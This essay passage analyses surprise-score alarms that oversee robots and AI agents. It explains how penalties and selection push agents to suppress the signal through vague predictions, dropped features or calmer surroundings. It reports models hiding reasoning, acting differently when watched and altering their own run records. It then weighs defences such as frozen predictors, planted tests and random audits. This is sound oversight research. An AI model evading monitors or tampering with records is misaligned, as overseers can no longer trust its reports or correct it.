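Better prediction makes accidents easier to detect. If a robot's usual prediction error at the parcel chute falls from 4 centimeters to 1, a parcel that slides 4 centimeters too far stands out. Hong's larger models brought no such benefit for slow sensor drift. The gain disappears if the model keeps learning while the robot works and comes to expect the fault. Suppose a new gripper drops 1% of boxes and a worn one drops 30%. A model that still expects the 1% rate gives each drop a surprise of 4.6. Once it has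 adjusted to the 30% rate, it gives each drop a surprise of only 1.2.

### When alarms cost reward

Designers have good reasons to discourage needless calls, and the simplest method is to reduce the agent's reward for each call. This penalty can also change which work the agent does.

Suppose a warehouse robot can pick items from a tidy aisle or from a bin of mixed returns. A returned item is worth 1 point and an item from the aisle 0.9. The returns are hard to predict, so 30% of those picks set off an alarm, compared with 1% in the aisle. If each alarm costs half a point, the average rewards are

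returns bin: 1 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

tidy aisle: 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

The robot learns to prefer the aisle, even though the returns matter more. It can learn this without any concept of a supervisor or an alarm.

Designers want the agent to avoid alarms in some ways, such as by carrying fragile boxes more slowly. But any behavior that lowers the surprise score also reduces the penalty. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone point out that an agent can always remove a mismatch by changing either its surroundings to fit the prediction or the prediction to fit its surroundings. Changing the prediction may well be easier.

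### The dark-room problem

An old objection to the free energy principle describes the extreme case of staying somewhere predictable. If living things act to minimize surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which is written as a conversation. Thornton argues that if an agent measures surprise only by how often it receives each kind of sensory input, its best strategy is to block its senses or move to the least stimulating place available.

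Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on the input. In a dark room, the variability of the input, H(s), is low for every agent, but the average surprise given a model, H(s | m), is low only for an agent whose model predicts a life in dark rooms, as a cave animal's might. An agent that expects a rich environment would be surprised by the dark and would leave.

Sun and Firestone accept that this reply explains why the agent would leave the room. But they worry that if people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, the same kind of prediction could explain anything they do. They also reject the simpler answer that hunger would drive the agent out. Citing the philosopher Colin Klein, they note that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies.

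*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) answers that an agent minimizing prediction error over the long term would explore, and so leave the dark room. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark) argues that some predictions about the body's needs are innate and heavily weighted, so the agent acts to make them come true instead of revising them.

This debate is about minds, and none of these papers tests an AI system's alarm. It does show that whether an agent could suppress the signal depends on what its model predicts. Most of the world models described so far predict what will follow from a given action, and they don't include an expectation that the robot will be working. If a robot parks facing a blank wall and chooses to stay still, its model predicts another image of the wall, and the surprise score is close to zero. Friston's reply helps a supervisor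 only if the model also predicts what a working robot would normally be doing.

A robot rewarded for moving boxes is unlikely to park all day, since it would earn no reward. The milder problem in the returns example is more realistic, because the robot keeps working and its output may look normal.

### Making the world more predictable

An agent can also change its surroundings so that less happens in them. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with this as their only aim. At each step, the agent fits a simple model to the situations it has met so far in the current episode. Its reward is the log-probability of the new situation under that model:

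reward = log p(new situation | earlier situations)

This reward measures how familiar a situation is, not whether it followed as expected from the last action, so it is closer to low novelty than to low prediction error. It still gives the agent a similar incentive to seek calm situations.

In Tetris, where new pieces keep arriving, the agent learned to clear rows because this kept the board nearly empty and therefore familiar. After training, it played almost perfectly without receiving the game's score. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

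In another task, enemies chased the agent through a haunted house with a safe room on the far side. The doors moved between episodes, so looking for them was surprising at first. With an extra bonus for exploration, the agent learned to accept more surprise early on to reach the room, where little would surprise it. An agent penalized for alarms could likewise accept a few calls to a human early on to reach a situation that triggers fewer later.

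The agents also made their surroundings match what the model already contained. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris model with pictures of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to look more like a checkerboard. A warehouse robot with a similar reward could do the same. If boxes had blocked the fire exit in all its training data, a clear exit would raise its surprise score, and putting the boxes back would lower it.

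Minimizing surprise helped in these games because most surprises were bad for the player. Berseth and colleagues expected the method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the agent acts, so doing nothing may keep surprise low. They also suggest that penalizing unusual behavior might keep an agent closer to what its designers intended. Even if it did, the penalty could make the alarm less informative.

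An agent can lower its surprise by influencing what people do. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the same kind of reward to a simulated agent that sets energy prices, and energy use became more consistent over the simulation. Here the effect is desirable, because steady demand helps an electricity grid.

An agent may learn to do this even when nobody rewards it for changing anything. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that change the distribution of their own inputs. In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. The bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared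 error now but makes the next step easier to predict.

Ordinary training, which corrected only the current error, almost never led to the bad prediction. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the bad prediction, even though the error measure had not changed, because selecting the best performers favored programs that made their own future easier to predict.

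Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service that tried to predict which articles people would click. Readers became more interested in topics they saw often, and some kinds of readers left. With selection, predictions improved faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in programs that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak predictors may not show the problem. Because the simulation was designed so that recommendations would change the audience, it can't show how common this is in real services.

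### Vague predictions and missing features

A world model can keep its surprise score low by making predictions so broad that almost any outcome fits them. In the earlier chute example, dividing the squared error by the predicted variance gave a score of 16 for a slide 4 centimeters too far. If the model widens its predicted standard deviation from 1 centimeter to 8, the same slide scores only 0.25. Training will favor the wider prediction if it adjusts the world model as well as the robot's actions and each alarm reduces the reward.

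Recalibrating the threshold can undo this if the model has become equally vague everywhere, because every score falls by the same factor and the threshold falls with them. That doesn't work if the model is vague only beside the chute, where most alarms used to occur. Failures there now score lower than ordinary steps elsewhere, so no single threshold can catch them without flagging much of the normal work.

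The encoder can also lower the score by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. In the extreme case, it turns every image into the same list of numbers, and the latent prediction error is always zero. It is more likely to leave out only some of the information. For example, people walk unpredictably, so the part of the latent state that records their positions might cause many of a robot's alarms, and dropping that part would remove those alarms.

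A penalty for collisions would encourage the encoder to keep information about people during training. It wouldn't do the same for features that matter to others but don't affect the robot's reward, such as whether a fire door is open. Berseth and colleagues note that including or excluding a type of observation changes how surprised an agent is, and they propose using this to shape its behavior. When the surprise score is used as an alarm, this effect is a reason not to let the agent's reward determine what the encoder keeps.

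### Evidence about deliberate suppression

A capable agent might deliberately keep its surprise score low, for example because calling a person would interrupt its plan. There appears to be no published case of an agent doing this to a world model's surprise score. The concern is based on the experiments in which agents learned to lower surprise, and on evidence that language models can influence what other kinds of monitors detect.

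Much of the recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight could become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later tracked the relevant properties in AISI's tests and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

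According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether a monitor was present. OpenAI reported separately that some of its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

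AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when unusual behavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it saw no sign that these trends would reverse on their own.

These findings are about monitors that read a model's reasoning or check its actions. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically another advanced AI agent. A surprise score instead compares a prediction with an observation. The findings apply most directly to agents that write down their own expectations, as VeriGUI does, because the agent controls that text. They are much weaker evidence about a robot whose world model is a separate network. If the score comes from stored records, though, OpenAI's report is a good reason to keep those records where the agent can't change them.

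### A separate, frozen predictor

The overseer can calculate surprise with its own world model, trained separately from the agent and then frozen. Neither the agent's reward nor its later experience can then make the model's predictions vaguer, remove its features or adapt it to a worn gripper. The agent also cannot choose which expectation the overseer uses.

Friston and colleagues describe a spectator who arrives for a football match and sees the players running around the edge of the pitch. If the spectator decides that this must be an athletics meeting, the scene is no longer surprising. Friston and colleagues regard this kind of model comparison as a sensible way to understand the world. But a supervisor who relies on an alarm needs to know that the event was supposed to be football. A frozen model keeps scoring events against the original expectation.

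A separate predictor could help with planned harm if it predicts the agent's next action based on runs that people have approved. Suppose the agent is 97% certain to delete a volume, but deletions made up only 0.1% of actions at that point in the approved runs. The surprise of the deletion is 0.03 nats for the agent and 6.9 nats for the overseer's predictor. Dubey's monitor works partly in this way, since it predicts features of the agent's behavior. A predictor that receives the agent's chosen action and predicts only the result would not help here, because it would also predict that the deleted volume disappears.

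A predictor of behavior would also flag a robot parked in front of a wall if its training data came from busy shifts. This is a practical use of Friston's reply to the dark-room problem, because the overseer expects the robot to be working. The predictor would not flag harm that was routine in the approved runs, such as the boxes in front of the fire exit. It also helps little if the agent makes its surroundings calmer, because a frozen model may predict a calm warehouse just as well.

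If the separate model predicts less accurately than the agent's, it will raise more false alarms. Suppose prediction errors at the chute have a standard deviation of about 1 centimeter for the agent's model and 2 for the overseer's, and the team wants an alarm for any error above 4 centimeters. If the errors follow a bell curve, the agent's model exceeds that limit on about 0.006% of normal slides and the overseer's on about 4.6%. At 400 slides a day, the agent's model would raise about one false alarm every 40 days, and the overseer's about 18 a day. Raising the limit to 8 centimeters would make the overseer's false alarms as rare as the agent's, but smaller faults would then go unnoticed.

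A frozen model also goes out of date when the products or the layout change. Retraining it on the agent's recent runs could teach it the agent's bad habits, so someone has to check the new data first. If the model relies on the agent's own camera, it will still miss anything the agent doesn't look at. A fixed ceiling camera would help, at some expense.

### Keeping alarms out of the reward

If rewarding an agent for raising fewer alarms causes problems, designers can leave both the surprise score and the number of calls to a human out of its reward. This removes the direct incentive to seek predictable situations or make vaguer predictions. It does not address agents that correctly predict their own harmful acts or already have some other reason to avoid a call.

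Waiting for a human can restore the incentive to suppress the signal, because the agent loses time it could spend earning reward. Suppose a robot earns a point for each box it moves and moves 20 an hour. A five-minute wait for a supervisor loses it about 1.7 points, even though alarms aren't part of its reward. The team could credit the robot for the wait at its usual rate. If the credit is too high, the robot will learn to cause alarms, much as an agent rewarded for surprise learns to watch static.

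Selection can also bring back the pressure to suppress the signal. A company that tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the one that made the fewest calls is doing by hand what Krueger and colleagues' selection step did automatically. That version may be the most competent, or it may have learned to avoid difficult work. To tell the difference, the company could compare how often each version calls on the same tasks, including some that should produce a call.

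Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy they call context swapping, which regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment. A learner that makes one copy easier to predict then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In their simple tests, this brought the unwanted behavior close to its usual level, but the behavior still occurred up to 20% of the time with some small populations. Context swapping worked poorly in the simulated news service. To use it, a warehouse company would need many similar sites to rotate its robots through.

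The main drawback of leaving alarms out of the reward is that the agent has no reason to avoid needless calls. The team has to limit them in other ways, such as setting the threshold more carefully or handling some alarms automatically.

### Penalizing vague predictions

The predictor can have its own training target, separate from the agent's reward, that penalizes vague predictions, such as negative log-likelihood. The table shows what happens when the actual standard deviation of slides is 1 centimeter and the model predicts a wider spread. It assumes a bell curve centered in the right place.

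| Predicted standard deviation (cm) | Squared error ÷ variance, slide 4 cm too far | Average negative log-likelihood, normal slides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

The vaguest model has the lowest alarm score for the bad slide but the worst average likelihood. A model trained only on likelihood therefore does best by predicting the true spread. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

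The penalty is an average, so a model that is only occasionally vague raises it very little. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 4 on 1% of steps, its average penalty rises by about 0.009, which a small reduction in alarm penalties could outweigh. The team should therefore check the predicted spread separately for each place and type of task. The method also requires a model that predicts probabilities, and it can't penalize errors in features the encoder has dropped.

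If the same rule became part of the agent's reward, the agent would learn to avoid the unpredictable chute, because even an accurate model gets worse likelihood scores where outcomes are more random. SMiRL's reward is a log-likelihood, and its agents learned to seek familiar situations. Designers should use the rule to train only the predictor, not the part of the agent that chooses actions.

### Planted events

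A team can check whether an older alarm still works by repeating the deliberate faults used to test it when it was new. For example, if the alarm used to go off nearly every time a worker swapped a light box for a heavy one that looked the same, and now goes off half the time, its signal has weakened. The cause could be a vague model, a missing feature or deliberate suppression by the agent.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how many events the alarm catches. If it catches all 20 planted events, the team can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of events of that kind. The tests also take up staff time, interrupt normal work and have to be safe to run on a busy floor.

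Planted events can't test for planned harm, because the surprise comes from the worker, not the agent's own plan. They also rely on the agent behaving the same way during a test as at other times, which is a reasonable assumption for a simple robot but a weaker one for advanced language models. According to 凤凰网科技, one model considered whether it was being evaluated in nearly every run of a pre-release test. A good result on planted events is therefore weaker evidence when the agent can recognize them.

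The team also shouldn't train the agent on the test events. An agent that has encountered the heavy box many times will learn to predict its weight, and the test will then show only that this box no longer surprises it.

### Random audits

Random audits don't depend on the surprise score, so they can find planned harm, avoided work and deliberate concealment. This works only if the auditor uses records or cameras that the agent doesn't control to see what it did.

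Random checks rarely find occasional problems, as the earlier example of unflagged tasks showed, but they are much better at finding habits. If a supervisor inspects the warehouse on a random 5% of evenings, a robot that blocks the fire exit every evening has about a 79% chance of being caught within 30 days and a 95% chance within 60. A single unauthorized transfer has only a 5% chance of being in the audited sample, and the money is gone before the audit happens. For an act that does lasting harm the first time, audits are a poor substitute for requiring approval beforehand.

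Auditors can also check runs in which the surprise score was unusually low. Suppose they audit every run whose highest score is below the highest score of each of 19 recorded normal runs. As in conformal calibration, this would add about 5% of normal runs to the workload. It could find a robot that has parked in front of a wall, a camera that has frozen or an encoder whose output no longer depends on its input. It would probably miss the robot at the fire exit, whose scores are like those of any other evening, so some audits still have to be random.
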